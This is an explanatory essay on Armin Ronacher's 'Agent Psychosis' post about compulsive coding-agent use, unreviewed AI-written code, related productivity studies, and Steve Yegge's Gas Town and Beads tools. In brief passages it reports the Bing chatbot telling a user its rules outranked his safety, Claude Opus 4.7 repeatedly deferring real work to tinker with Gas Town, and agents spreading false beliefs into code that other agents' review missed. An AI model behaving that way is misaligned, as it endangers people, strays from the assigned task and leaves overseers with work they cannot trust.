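# Armin Ronacher's "Agent Psychosis": compulsive use of coding agents and unreviewed code

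## Ronacher's own use of coding agents and where the post fits

*Agent Psychosis*, subtitled "Are We Going Insane?", is an essay about programming with AI that Armin Ronacher, a programmer who works with AI every day, published on his blog on 18 January 2026. He describes people who barely sleep, run many AI programs side by side and send strangers code that nobody has read. He asks whether he and his fellow enthusiasts are losing their judgement, but leaves the question open. He concludes that AI agents are amazing and a huge productivity boost, but also "massive slop machines if you turn off your brain". He and others use "slop" to mean AI output that someone passes on without care or checking. Ronacher uses "psychosis" figuratively and offers no medical evidence or diagnosis.

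The post mattered partly because many programmers build on Ronacher's work. He created Flask, a Python framework for building websites that began as an April Fools' experiment, and Jinja, the template engine Flask uses to produce pages. AI Engineer's *Armin Ronacher*, a speaker profile from a conference for people who build with AI, covers the rest of his career. He spent a decade at the software company Sentry, where he worked on infrastructure and developer tools and led its first European engineering office, in Vienna. He left in March 2025 and later that year founded Earendil, a public-benefit company, with Colin Daymond Hanna. Earendil was still nearly unknown when the post came out. Ronacher introduced it nine days later in *Colin and Earendil* (2026), where he wrote that the founders were excited about the future and "equally vigilant of it".

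### The terms

A language model by itself only produces text. A coding agent is a language model run in a program, called the harness, that lets it read and edit files, run commands and act on the results until it has completed a programming task. The harness supplies the tools, returns their results to the model and controls when the model continues or stops. Michael Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, compares the model to a brain and the software around it to a body. In *The Coming Loop* (2026), Ronacher describes how the model repeatedly calls tools to do things like read a file, edit it or run the tests, taking in each result, until it gives an answer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known coding agents. Pi is a small open-source one that the programmer Mario Zechner created and that Ronacher uses and helps develop. Providers measure and bill model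 use by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one.

Outsiders propose changes to an open-source project by sending pull requests, which a maintainer, someone responsible for what goes into the project, reviews and accepts or rejects. Vibe coding means having a model write software without reading the code it produces. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, calls it the less responsible subset of AI-assisted programming. How much of the code a model wrote matters little to this distinction. Willison quotes a developer who had an AI assistant write every line of a Python library but rejects the label, because he had engineered the library himself and could judge what the assistant produced. Ronacher's complaints in January are mostly about vibe coding in this sense. He doesn't use agents this way for most of his own work, though he admits to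 lapses.

### From refusal to reliance

Ronacher was wary of AI at first. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web, was insisting to users that they had the year wrong, and it told one of them that its rules mattered more than not harming him. Ronacher responded with *I Think AI Would Kill my Wife* (2023). He imagined a person strapped to a chair in front of a gun, with a motor on the trigger that the chatbot could activate by sending a web request, and he bet that the chance of it doing so was "not that small". He argued that the chatbot was dangerous if connected to anything with real consequences, whether or not it was sentient, because it had learned from human text and humans do stupid things.

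In the same essay, Ronacher recalls joking about giving ChatGPT a shell, the command line through which a programmer controls a computer, and letting it run live services. He thought it obvious that nobody should do this. He expected that the model would probably delete data at random if a database was running out of disk space.

By June 2025 Ronacher was using a coding agent, a language model with access to a shell, for most of his work. In *AI Changes Everything* (2025) he reported that he now mostly used Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off". The reversal is less complete than it sounds, because running live services is riskier than editing code on a laptop. He recalled the old essay about his wife and said that, coming from a world of deterministic machines, he had needed time to accept the messiness of what agents do. He said he did not program any faster, but felt as though he had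 gained 30% more time in his day. He could make coffee or take his youngest child to the playground while the agent worked.

That figure is Ronacher's impression, and it refers to time freed rather than software produced. His January 2026 claim of a "huge productivity boost" is bigger, and he gave no measurement for it either.

In his "hands-off" routine, Ronacher alternated between giving instructions, reading a book and reviewing the changes, and he compared himself to an engineering lead with a virtual intern. The label could suggest vibe coding, but he was still reading the code. The piece was still very enthusiastic about AI. He compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the printing press, and he could not understand why so many engineers he respected were resisting it.

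By December 2025, Ronacher's enthusiasm for coding agents was mixed with some worry. In *A Year Of Vibes* (2025), his review of the year, he described a growing obsession with Claude Code. He had published 36 posts that year, almost 18% of everything on his blog since 2007, and had around a hundred conversations about AI with programmers, founders and others. He also found it increasingly hard not to form parasocial bonds with some of his tools, meaning one-sided attachments like those people form with celebrities. For two years he had trained himself to think of models as "mere token tumblers", but this no longer worked. He disliked the word "agent" because he thought agency and responsibility should stay with humans, but he had no better word.

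Ronacher wrote that he had not managed "to give in to the machine". He still treated the work as regular software engineering and reviewed a lot. Other people had given in completely, some quite successfully, and he did not yet know how to reason about that, but he found their pull requests "rage-inducing". Contribution guidelines and templates had done little to stop them, so he suggested that the remedy might come from vocal supporters of AI engineering speaking out on what good behaviour with agents looks like.

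Less than a month later, he spoke out himself. *Agent Psychosis* opens with the same grievance in nearly the same words. Ronacher wrote that many pull requests now look like "an insult to one's time", and that when a maintainer objects, the sender does not see what they did wrong. "We're not luddites," he wrote of maintainers like himself, and he mentioned his own two months of sleepless prompting. He also admitted to having sent "vibeslop" to other people's projects, and linked to his own pull requests to Pi.

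As an answer to December's call, though, the post covers bad behaviour much more fully than good. Ronacher says that good results require the human to provide context, make the trade-offs and use what they know, and that maintainers badly need to say no. Beyond that, he only tentatively suggests better tools for signalling quality and showing what the AI did, or a culture that corrects itself as people run into problems. He gives no rule for what a considerate AI-assisted pull request looks like.

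### After January 2026

Ronacher stayed involved with agents after the post, so it did not mark a turn against them. In April 2026 his firm, Earendil, acquired Pi, the project to which he had sent his slop. Zechner joined the firm and announced the move in *I've sold out* (2026). In *Mario and Earendil* (2026), Ronacher wrote that he wanted "more thought rather than more throughput" from such tools. He added that if people only used them to make slop faster, they would have missed the opportunity entirely.

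The purchase also gave him a commercial stake in coding agents. In December he had warned that many people with opinions about these products have a financial interest in one of them, which may shape what they see. That warning now applies to him, though mostly to his praise, because someone who sells a harness has little to gain from saying that agents produce rubbish, unless he means agents running in competitors' harnesses.

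At his company, Earendil, Ronacher tries to use coding agents while leaving important decisions to people. According to AI Engineer, Earendil's engineers keep explicit boundaries between components, send all database queries through one central place, and choose distinctive function names so that both people and models can navigate the code. Automatic checks reject code that hides failures. Ronacher wants software to make the mechanical corrections and a human to decide on matters such as permissions, new dependencies and changes to a database's structure. He and his colleague Cristina Poncela Cubeiro explained the reasoning in "The Friction Is Your Judgment", a talk at a conference in London in April. They argued that agents increase the amount of code but not the number of people responsible for it when it fails.

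He also kept experimenting. In June he wrote that he loved automated loops for measuring things and generating ideas, though he distrusted them for code meant to last. In July he wrote in *The Tower Keeps Rising* (2026) that he had no doubt an agent makes an individual developer "dramatically more capable", but he worried about what happens to a team's common understanding. In September he let a new OpenAI model run for 35 hours and got nothing of value, but he still called such models amazing in *Astra for Coding* (2026).

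*The Center Has a Bias* (April 2026) gives a general defence of this position. Ronacher argues that debates about a new technology split into people who reject it and people who adopt it with almost religious enthusiasm, and he counts himself in the centre. He thinks the centre leans towards use, because a person has to work with a coding agent for weeks to get past both the first disappointment and the honeymoon and be able to say where it helps and where it breaks. Anyone who has done that will look like an adopter from outside. He therefore claims that engaging with agents doesn't mean endorsing them, and that some of the best criticism of them comes from heavy users. His example is Zechner, who built a coding agent and is among the field's most vocal critics.

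This explains how one person could write both the enthusiastic post of June 2025 and the alarmed one of January, but it is weaker as a rule about whose opinion to trust. The developer Ronacher pictured in January, awake at 3 a.m. with a tenth agent running and sure of never having been more productive, has also spent weeks using agents. Ronacher acknowledges that "usage does not automatically create wisdom", because adopters may enjoy the novelty or need to justify the time they have spent. He gives users no way to tell which kind they have become, and in January he had said that people might find out only by looking back. The rule is also weak when applied to non-users, because a maintainer who has never used an agent can judge perfectly well how burdensome an afternoon of worthless pull requests is. Ronacher allows that people who never tried a technology have sometimes seen its problems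 first, and cites cryptocurrency as a case where resistance looked sensible in hindsight.

In *AI and Irontown* (9 November 2026), Ronacher says he uses AI every day and finds it "genuinely empowering", but that much of its harm will fall on people who are not going to benefit. He compares AI to the iron in *Princess Mononoke*, Hayao Miyazaki's animated film about a mining town at war with a forest, which he had rewatched. The town's ruler gives work and dignity to people with leprosy and to former sex workers, but her ironworks also destroy the forest and produce guns. Ronacher sees AI as similarly giving power to people who had been shut out, while harming others. His January post was about harm to users who could not stop and maintainers with full inboxes, whereas the November post includes people with no connection to software. His view of the holdouts had also changed. Their resistance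 baffled him in June 2025, but by November 2026 he found it "no surprise" that AI feels like a threat to many.

Later that month he described one such case in *Bob's Company* (2026), a parable about the owner of a small software firm who becomes obsessed with coding agents. Bob dismisses all but three of his 16 engineers and has those three review what his agent produced over the weekend. He is happy because he feels he is building again. Ronacher says he cannot tell how many Bobs exist, so the story is evidence only of what worries him.

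### A critic's objection

Not everyone accepted that Ronacher was in the centre. In December 2025 he had asked on Mastodon whether the social network was still massively against AI or had moved towards acceptance. Several people replied that he should say "LLM" (large language model), since "AI" covers many older things that few people object to. Ronacher saw no point in the distinction, and said that one can work with specific concerns but not with "abstract fears". Ivan Sagalaev, the principal author of the code-highlighting library highlight.js, answered on his own blog that people had concrete harms in mind, such as polluted information, lost privacy, environmental damage, a financial bubble, wealth flowing to people he considers dangerous, and "vibed" code that nobody knows how to fix. He added that Ronacher had said he was concerned about how society would deal with AI, but had not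 shown what he was doing about it. Sagalaev was most irritated by the tone of inevitability, in which the sensible course is to accept what is coming and think only within those limits. He granted that a person may want to discuss the technology alone, and pointed out that Willison does so without any backlash.

The January post addresses part of this. It is concrete where the Mastodon thread was dismissive, it discusses code that nobody understands at length, and in it Ronacher asks whether he is the one missing something. It also touches on the economics, since Ronacher thought the price of tokens was almost certainly subsidised. It does not discuss privacy, the environment or the concentration of wealth. *The Center Has a Bias* lists environmental impact among the legitimate criticisms but does not discuss it further.

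Ronacher has conceded least on his claim that the technology is inevitable. His position in the Irontown essay is roughly that it is here to stay, but that objections to it should still change how people use it. He writes there of "the choices we still have", but whether to have the technology at all is never one of them. In June 2025 he said AI was "out of the bottle". In June 2026 he said of automated loops that "the question is not whether we will loop because clearly we will", and in November that the question was "not whether there will be iron".

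## How compulsive use can weaken a developer's judgement

*Agent Psychosis* explains how a capable programmer comes to overrate their own work. Results arrive within minutes and feel good, which Ronacher calls a dopamine loop. Agents make it very easy to start a project, but using and polishing it take as much work as before, so starting another is always more tempting than finishing the last. The agent goes along with whatever the user proposes, and other enthusiasts applaud. As long as no outsider reads the code, nobody challenges the user, who grows surer that it all makes sense. The user is corrected when someone outside the circle sees the work, such as a maintainer who rejects it.

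Working with coding agents removes some of the obstacles that used to make programmers stop working. "Earlier, you'd stop because you got stuck," the founder Bhavin Sheth told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Sheth would plan to finish one more thing and still be working in the early hours.

### The dæmon comparison

Ronacher compares people's relationships with agents that have memory to those between humans and dæmons in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials* novels. Every human in the novels has a dæmon, an animal companion that is the visible form of the person's soul. It talks and acts for itself, and separation from it is painful. Users similarly come to depend on their agents and look to them for approval. Some who had never programmed gain powerful new abilities through an agent, then lose them whenever they reach their subscription's usage limit.

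Ronacher says that working with an agent is not genuine collaboration, because the human drives it and can lead the machine to agree. A colleague might refuse or want something else. If the agent is more like a part of the user, its approval is not a second opinion, though it feels like one. Ronacher says "their dæmon told them it was good," meaning the agent, to explain why contributors are sincerely puzzled when he rejects their code.

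Ronacher also complains about people who give in to whatever the machine says. This can be consistent with the claim that the human is driving, because a user who sets a vague goal and lets the agent fill in everything else has chosen the direction without judging any of the details. The comparison works less well when the agent runs tests, since a failing test is evidence against the user's view however agreeable the model is.

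### What Ronacher saw

Ronacher draws mainly on his own experience. His two months of sleepless prompting began when Peter Steinberger, an iOS developer and entrepreneur, got him hooked on Claude. He built many tools and felt great about quite a few of them, then realised that he did not use them or that they did not work as he had thought. He had noticed the pull early on. In a 2025 talk that Willison wrote up, he passed on a friend's description of Claude Code as catnip for programmers and called it "incredibly addicting". But he took longer to see that he did not want much of what he was building.

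Ronacher had also seen other people's coding sessions, in which some users role-played with the agent, swore at it, or wrote in made-up slang. Others forced it towards a badly defined goal without caring about the effect on the rest of the code. His description of a developer running a tenth agent at 3 a.m. also comes from these observations, and he wonders how often that person is him. He does not say how many sessions he saw or compare the code they produced. Strange prompting may lead to bad code, or people who don't understand a system may both prompt strangely and produce bad code.

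Steinberger describes himself in a very similar way. *Just One More Prompt* is the text of his talk at Claude Code Anonymous, a London meetup he helped organise, where he introduced himself as a "Claudoholic". When he texted friends at 4 a.m., they were still up too. He had built an app for reaching his coding agents from his phone, then realised it gave him better access to "my drug". He was also having a wonderful time. He had burned out after selling his company in 2021 and barely touched a computer for three years, and agents had brought his enthusiasm back. But he had started that company at the same pace, and says he always works in intense waves, so agents may have revived an old habit.

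Ronacher claims that using agents feels compulsive, that it distorts people's sense of what they have produced, and that communities of enthusiasts make things worse. These claims need different evidence.

### Compulsion and fatigue

Many users say they find it hard to stop using agents. Axios, in *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026), quoted Ronacher's post alongside several similar stories. Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI co-founder who coined "vibe coding", was spending 16 hours a day directing agents. Quentin Rousseau, co-founder of the software company Rootly, could not sleep for months after switching to agents and eventually needed prescription medication. Willison, who is generally keen on the tools, saw elements of gambling and addiction in how people use them.

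Some of these stories suggest a cause that Ronacher leaves out. A subscription allowance that expires gives people a reason to keep going even if the work has stopped being fun. Karpathy gets nervous when he has tokens left near the end of the month and rushes to use them up. Another founder, Naz Avo, told LeadDev that he skipped sleep because he had not reached his daily limits.

These stories come mostly from founders and well-known enthusiasts, who may not be typical. Axios also points out that serious programmers pulled all-nighters long before AI. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a study of experienced developers, found that they do not vibe code.

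A broader survey found much less that resembled addiction. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) questioned 119 software professionals about using language models at work. They define dependence as routine use of a tool because it is useful, overreliance as trusting it beyond its abilities, and addiction as compulsive use despite harm. Most respondents described dependence. Addiction-like reports were less common and mainly concerned emotional attachment or trouble moderating use rather than a real loss of control. The survey was meant to explore experiences, not measure how common they are, and it covered language models generally, so it offers little evidence about people who run agents all night. Self-reports are also a weak test for addiction because people with an addiction often play down its consequences.

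One experiment seems to point the other way. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 11 participants. Each worked for 20 minutes with an agent that edited files directly and 20 minutes with a chat assistant whose suggestions they could apply themselves. One session was on the participant's own project and the other on unfamiliar code. With the agent, a measure of how drawn people are to an activity stayed near neutral, even on their own projects, and mental load was if anything higher than with the chat assistant.

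This is very weak evidence against compulsion. Only five participants used the agent on their own project, and the headset recorded a usable signal for only three of them. Twenty minutes in a laboratory is also unlikely to get anyone hooked. And a person can want to keep prompting while caring little about the result, which is roughly what Ronacher says happened to him.

Fatigue is easier to study. Julie Bedard and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and published the results in Harvard Business Review in March 2026, as *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. "Brain fry" is their term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios, in *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), reported that 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it at some point. ITPro reported that the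 figure was 18% among software engineers and 26% in marketing.

Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reported that workers whose use of AI required more oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue. Self-reported productivity rose among people using up to three AI tools but fell sharply among those using four or more.

A single survey can't show that the fourth tool caused the drop. The question about brain fry also relied on people's own judgement that AI had tired them. And fatigue isn't the same as compulsion, since an employer can exhaust someone who would happily stop. The finding about oversight is still a problem for Ronacher, who wants people to keep checking what agents produce. The checking may wear them out, and a tired reviewer could well start approving code without reading it.

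An eight-month study of a 200-person US technology firm, also described by Rogelberg, provides better evidence that work spreads into the rest of life. The researchers, led from the University of California at Berkeley, concluded that AI made work more intense and weakened the boundary between work and non-work. That fits the first part of Ronacher's account, though a heavier workload could produce the same result without compulsive use.

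### Misjudging the work

Rachel Thomas's essay for the AI group fast.ai, *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), uses Ronacher's story to explain how a person could feel productive while achieving little. She starts from flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a task that matches a person's skills and gives clear feedback. Gambling researchers describe a harmful version called "dark flow". On some slot machines, a player can bet 20 cents and win back 15, and the machine plays celebratory noises even though the player has lost 5 cents. Thomas thinks freshly generated code can mislead in the same way, because it looks like progress and its bugs may take weeks or months to show up.

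The slot machine comparison fits Ronacher's unused tools quite well. It describes coding agents in general less well, because a slot machine pays out at random whatever the player does, while a programmer can test the code and get better results by giving better instructions. Thomas accepts that expertise helps but thinks its effect is hard to see.

Thomas's main figures come from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers carried out 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, says the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that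 were already old when Thomas wrote. *The data has changed*, a reply to her, noted the age of the tools and that METR had warned against concluding that AI fails to speed up most developers.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, supports that objection. It reported on a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The 2025 slowdown is therefore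 a poor guide to how fast developers work now. But the follow-up gives no new figure for the gap between how fast developers feel and how fast they are, which is what matters for Ronacher's argument.

People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes another trial, with simpler and better-defined tasks, in which participants guessed that AI had made them about 35% more productive, but the actual gain was larger. Across the field, though, overestimates are more common. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found that results based on developers' perceptions were more positive than objective ones.

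Ronacher misjudged the value of his tools more than his speed. He did build many of them quickly, but few were worth having. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about this difference. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suggests that people take on extra tasks because AI has made them easy, such as building a dashboard that few people need. Even the value estimates may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported enormous gains. It could see the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

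People can misjudge quality as well as value. Schutz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers using an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure.

This evidence makes it plausible that agent users overrate their output, but it doesn't show that compulsion is the reason. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their speed during ordinary paid work, with no sign that their use was compulsive. To test Ronacher's account, researchers would have to check whether compulsive users misjudge their work more than people who use the same tools in moderation, and none of these studies made that comparison.

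### Enthusiasts encouraging each other

The claim about communities has the least evidence. Ronacher describes circles on Discord and X where people hype each other's creations without checking how they work, and his main example is Gas Town, Steve Yegge's system for running many agents at once. His own episode began with a friend's encouragement. Thomas's quotation omits this detail because she replaced "When Peter first got me hooked" with wording that says Ronacher got hooked but doesn't mention Peter.

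Competition probably plays some part. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy told an interviewer he felt nervous about not being at the forefront of the field. But enthusiasts also warn each other. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, had posted about his own sleepless nights, but when a founder boasted that his chief technology officer had not slept for 36 hours, Tan replied that this was unhealthy. Yegge himself has written about an "AI vampire" that drives people to overwork. Claude Code Anonymous was partly a joke, but Steinberger ended his talk there by saying it was time to slow down and asking the others for their strategies.

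A side result of METR's survey is the closest thing to a measurement of how colleagues' beliefs affect a developer's sense of productivity. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, and METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. If so, colleagues' attitudes can change how productive a person feels, and could make them more or less careful. But METR's staff may also do different kinds of work, and nobody has tested whether a group that is excited about AI has the opposite effect.

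### The word "psychosis"

When Ronacher wrote, "AI psychosis" already referred to chatbot users losing touch with reality, for instance by developing delusions that the chatbot agrees with over long conversations. An article from McGill University discusses this sense, citing a paper by Lucy Osler of the University of Exeter. Ronacher's use also involves a machine that agrees too easily. But clinical psychosis is a break with reality that may need urgent treatment, whereas Ronacher's developers overrate their software and can discover this by having someone else read the code.

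Programmers used the word "psychosis" more and more loosely during 2026. Karpathy said in March that he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December, meaning that he was obsessively trying to find out what agents could do. Tan called his own experience "cyber psychosis". The software engineer Tom Dale came closer to the medical sense in a remark that Willison quoted in February. He said nearly every engineer he had talked to was having some degree of mental health crisis, and described near-manic episodes and compulsive use of agents. Dale was giving his impression from these conversations, not a diagnosis.

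Angelo (2026) reported in *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from 'AI psychosis'* that by May, Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, was applying the term to executives who see only the "happy path", where everything works. Their mistake has little to do with staying up all night at a keyboard.

Ronacher's post found a receptive audience. The web designer Jim Nielsen said it captured the moment in tech, and Digital Humanities Now republished the part of Thomas's essay that quotes it. But in online arguments about "AI psychosis", some programmers objected that the label trivialises a serious illness and treats a disagreement about speed and reliability as a symptom. The second objection applies less to Ronacher than to most, since he said he might be affected himself.

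## Gas Town, Beads and other projects the post criticised

Ronacher's main examples of slop are Beads and Gas Town, two tools by Steve Yegge, a programmer known for his long blog posts and his years at Amazon and Google. *Agent Psychosis* calls the pair "the complete celebration of slop loops". Beads, released in October 2025, is an issue tracker that lists bugs and tasks for coding agents. Gas Town, launched on 1 January 2026, is an orchestrator, which hands out work to many coding agents at once and collects their results.

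### How the tools work

A language model can only process a limited amount of text at a time. A long session with an agent eventually reaches that limit, and a new session starts without the old one's contents. Beads gets round this by storing the tasks outside the session. Each task, or "bead", has an ID, a description, a status and an assignee, and can depend on other tasks. An agent runs a command to list the tasks that nothing is blocking, then claims one. The records are stored in Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, so an agent in a new session can look up what has happened and carry on.

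Gas Town runs ordinary coding agents, usually Claude Code, and gives each one a prompt for a particular role. In an example from *Welcome to Gas Town*, Yegge (2026) notices that the status bar shows the wrong number of projects. He reports this to the Mayor, the agent he talks to most, and adds "file it and sling it". The Mayor creates a bead for the bug and assigns it to another agent, often a polecat, a temporary worker. The polecat's instructions require it to start on any work assigned to it. It changes the code, submits a merge request (also called a pull request) and shuts down.

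Other polecats may have changed the same code in the meantime, so their changes may conflict. An agent called the Refinery merges the finished changes into the main version of the project one at a time, reworking them if necessary. Gas Town tracks the whole request as a "convoy" and notifies the user when it is finished.

The Witness watches the polecats on one project and helps any that get stuck. The Deacon does a similar job for the whole system. A background program prompts the Deacon every couple of minutes, and the Deacon prompts the other agents to keep working. They need prompting because Claude Code often waits for user input even when instructed to start. Yegge found that almost any message would get it going, including one about the moon being made of green cheese. Another agent, Boot, exists only to check on the Deacon.

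Ronacher's post opens with a passage from the *Gas Town Emergency User Manual*, which Yegge had published five days earlier. Yegge explains, roughly, that you can use the temporary workers without the agent that merges their changes, and even without the agents that supervise them. You can tell the coordinating agent to stop the project's other agents and have the workers put their changes straight into the main version, or the workers can propose changes for the coordinator to merge. He says the merging agent is useful when you have planned in great detail and have a long list of tasks.

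That is fairly ordinary advice about skipping steps in a workflow. Steve Klabnik, a programmer known for his work on Rust, had already made this point a few days before Ronacher's post. His *How to think about Gas Town* describes the system as a set of projects with bug trackers and some agents that fix the bugs. He thought somebody was bound to try it. He also recognised its supervisors and mailboxes from Erlang, a programming language long used for systems that must keep running when parts of them fail.

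Klabnik thought the strange names were deliberate. He suggested that Yegge, knowing his projects attract attention, might use weirdness as the Surrealists did, to draw in like-minded people and put off everyone else. Klabnik was guessing, as he had not spoken to Yegge, and he had not tried Gas Town either. He called it "aggressively not rigorous" but thought relaxing rigour could make sense in an experiment.

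The designer Maggie Appleton also treated Gas Town as an experiment worth studying. Her essay, *Gas Town's agent patterns, design bottlenecks, and vibecoding at scale* (2026), covers ways of organising agents and how design becomes the bottleneck when agents write the code. Yegge had run into this himself, and wrote that the hardest problem, apart from keeping Gas Town running properly, was probably supplying it with enough plans.

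Both essays are a good answer to Ronacher's complaint that Gas Town looks like "a Mad Max cult" from the outside, but they do much less to answer his complaints about the software.

### Checking Ronacher's charges

Ronacher wrote that Beads had 240,000 lines of code of "abysmal" quality. The size is about right, as Yegge had put it at 225,000 lines on 1 January. The quality is harder to judge from outside, but Yegge could not vouch for it because he had never looked at the code.

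Some of Beads' bulk was intentional. Agents use Beads by typing commands on its command line, and when they guessed at commands that did not exist, Yegge added them until nearly every guess worked, according to his explanation in Willison's collection of posts about him. This is a sensible way to design for users that guess, but it also keeps the program growing, which was one of Ronacher's objections.

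Ronacher's remark that all this code "manages markdown files in GitHub repositories" is wrong. Beads was meant to replace the plans that agents often write in Markdown, a simple format for text documents. According to an older copy of its README, the project's introductory page, Beads stored tasks as structured records in JSONL, a format with one record per line, and kept a copy in a small database for speed. By April 2026, according to a later README, it had moved to Dolt, a database that keeps a history of changes as Git does. Ronacher was probably joking about how little the program did for its size, but an issue tracker that many agents can update at once is harder to build than a folder of notes.

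Ronacher linked his complaints about Gas Town's performance to bug reports. In one, Gas Town started seven processes just to find out which version of Beads was installed. The check timed out with 17 or more sessions running, according to the report as quoted by a commenter in the Hacker News discussion of Appleton's essay. That is a serious fault in a system that Yegge said could handle 20 to 30 agents. Ronacher also linked to a report that the diagnostic command "gt doctor" timed out completely. According to Gas Town's *Diagnostics Commands*, the command looks for problems such as missing files and bad configuration. One report is enough to show that the fault existed, but not how many users had it.

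Ronacher also said that people were finding Beads almost impossible to uninstall, and linked to the project's removal instructions. An anonymous Hacker News user who had thought Beads was phenomenal when it first came out had the same complaint, writing that it installs hooks and daemons that refuse "to let go". Hooks are scripts that run automatically in response to events such as a change to the code, and daemons are background programs. According to the older README, Beads did use a daemon.

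Ronacher's charge that the documentation reads like slop is partly a matter of taste. The Beads README is short and clear compared with the three Beads documents he linked to. But Yegge's manual describes a more serious problem in Gas Town, where agents wrongly assumed that polecats sit idle between jobs instead of disappearing. This mistake got into the code, comments and documentation "all the time", and other agents picked it up from there. Yegge called such errors "heresies" and tried to prevent them by putting the project's principles into every agent's starting instructions.

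Ronacher didn't mention the worst fault, which was data loss. In October 2025, the Beads README carried a warning that the tool could duplicate or lose data when people used it for several streams of work. Gas Town later had weeks of "massive data loss", as Yegge recalled in *Gas Town*, his announcement of version 1.0. He also admitted that the old storage design in Beads had been inherently fragile.

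### Yegge's case for working this way

Yegge had warned users about much of this, and one of his rules for them was "Do not use Gas Town." In his launch post, he said that Gas Town was less than three weeks old, entirely vibe coded and extremely expensive, and that he had never seen its code and never cared to.

Yegge argued that total output mattered more than care with any single task. He compared work in Gas Town to fish slopped into barrels at the docks, where some fall out but more are always coming. Agents fix some bugs two or three times, lose other fixes, and misplace designs that then have to be redone. He accepted this because the system still got through huge amounts of work.

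Twelve days after the launch, Yegge reported that he had merged more than 100 pull requests from nearly 50 contributors, adding 44,000 lines of code that no human had looked at. In the same post he said he had "carefully reviewed" and merged 25 pull requests that day. Both statements can be true only if reviewing does not mean reading the code. One of his agents sorts incoming pull requests into easy ones, which other agents merge, and harder ones, which he considers with an agent's help. He reads the agents' reports on the changes and decides what to do.

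Ronacher's phrase "almost no quality control" is a little unfair to Yegge. Gas Town can have one group of agents review the code and another fix what they found, and repeat this until the reviewers have only minor complaints. The weakness is that agents do all the checking. They might share the mistaken beliefs of the agents that wrote the code, and Yegge said such beliefs, which he calls "heresies", did get through review.

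Yegge's warnings also partly promoted Gas Town. He told readers they were not ready for it, then promised that the few who stayed would become superheroes. In April he said that early users ignoring his warnings was "just what I'd hoped for". He also described checking on his agents as the fun part, when "you get to see where all your slot machines landed". He meant this as a recommendation, though Thomas used the same comparison as a criticism.

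People who tried Gas Town had mixed results. One Hacker News user got it to build a simple to-do app from effectively one prompt, but had to help it work around its own bugs and thought it had wasted a lot of tokens. The user thought Beads with a single agent would have taken about as long but needed more prompting. According to Yegge's list of press coverage, the Harvard Business Review article on "brain fry" quoted an early user who said there was too much going on to comprehend and described "a palpable sense of stress watching it".

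### Version 1.0, Gas City and the August statement

For a few months Gas Town looked like a success. Yegge reported in *Vibe Maintainer* that by the end of March he was getting close to 50 pull requests a day across Gas Town and Beads, and that more than 1,000 people had contributed. On 3 April he released version 1.0 of both. He said that Gas Town had been stable for weeks and that people were building real things with it. As an example, he described a communications worker and a colleague, neither of them programmers, who had built a replacement for an expensive online service. Their company was preparing to switch to it.

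Gas City, a toolkit for building orchestrators that can also run a copy of Gas Town, came out later that month. Julian Knutsen and Chris Sells made it by rewriting Gas Town from the ground up. Yegge said in a note to *Welcome to Gas City* that he had moved all his own work to Gas City by May. The company Kilo launched a hosted version of Gas Town the same month.

In August, Yegge gave a much bleaker account. He wrote in *The Shape of Things to Come* (2026) that Gas Town had "effectively burned down" and that he had "only ever wound up using it to build itself". He mainly blamed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. He said Gas Town had worked brilliantly with versions up to 4.6, but 4.7 always put off real work to do "just two more things" to Gas Town itself. He also said that Gas Town had other problems and took too much effort to keep running.

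The first part of that statement is hard to take literally. His launch post listed four projects that Gas Town managed, including Beads and his online game Wyvern, and in January he was using Gas Town every day to work on Beads. But Beads is part of the same system, so he may have meant that Gas Town never helped him make anything except tools for running agents.

Yegge's account supports Ronacher's suspicion that other enthusiasts were, like him, building tools they hardly used. Yegge says that Gas Town took 2,000 commits in its first 17 days and months of work after that, and that he used it only to work on Gas Town itself. Outsiders did get some use out of it, as the communications worker's project shows.

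Gas Town's collapse is weaker evidence about unread code. Yegge blamed a change in the model's behaviour, and Gas Town would have been exposed to such a change even if he had read every line. It controlled its agents largely through written instructions, so it depended on how a particular model responded to them. Yegge had told Software Engineering Daily (2026) in February that Opus 4.5 was the model that got Gas Town launched. Still, a simpler system that its maintainer understood might have been easier to adapt to Opus 4.7, though nobody has tested this.

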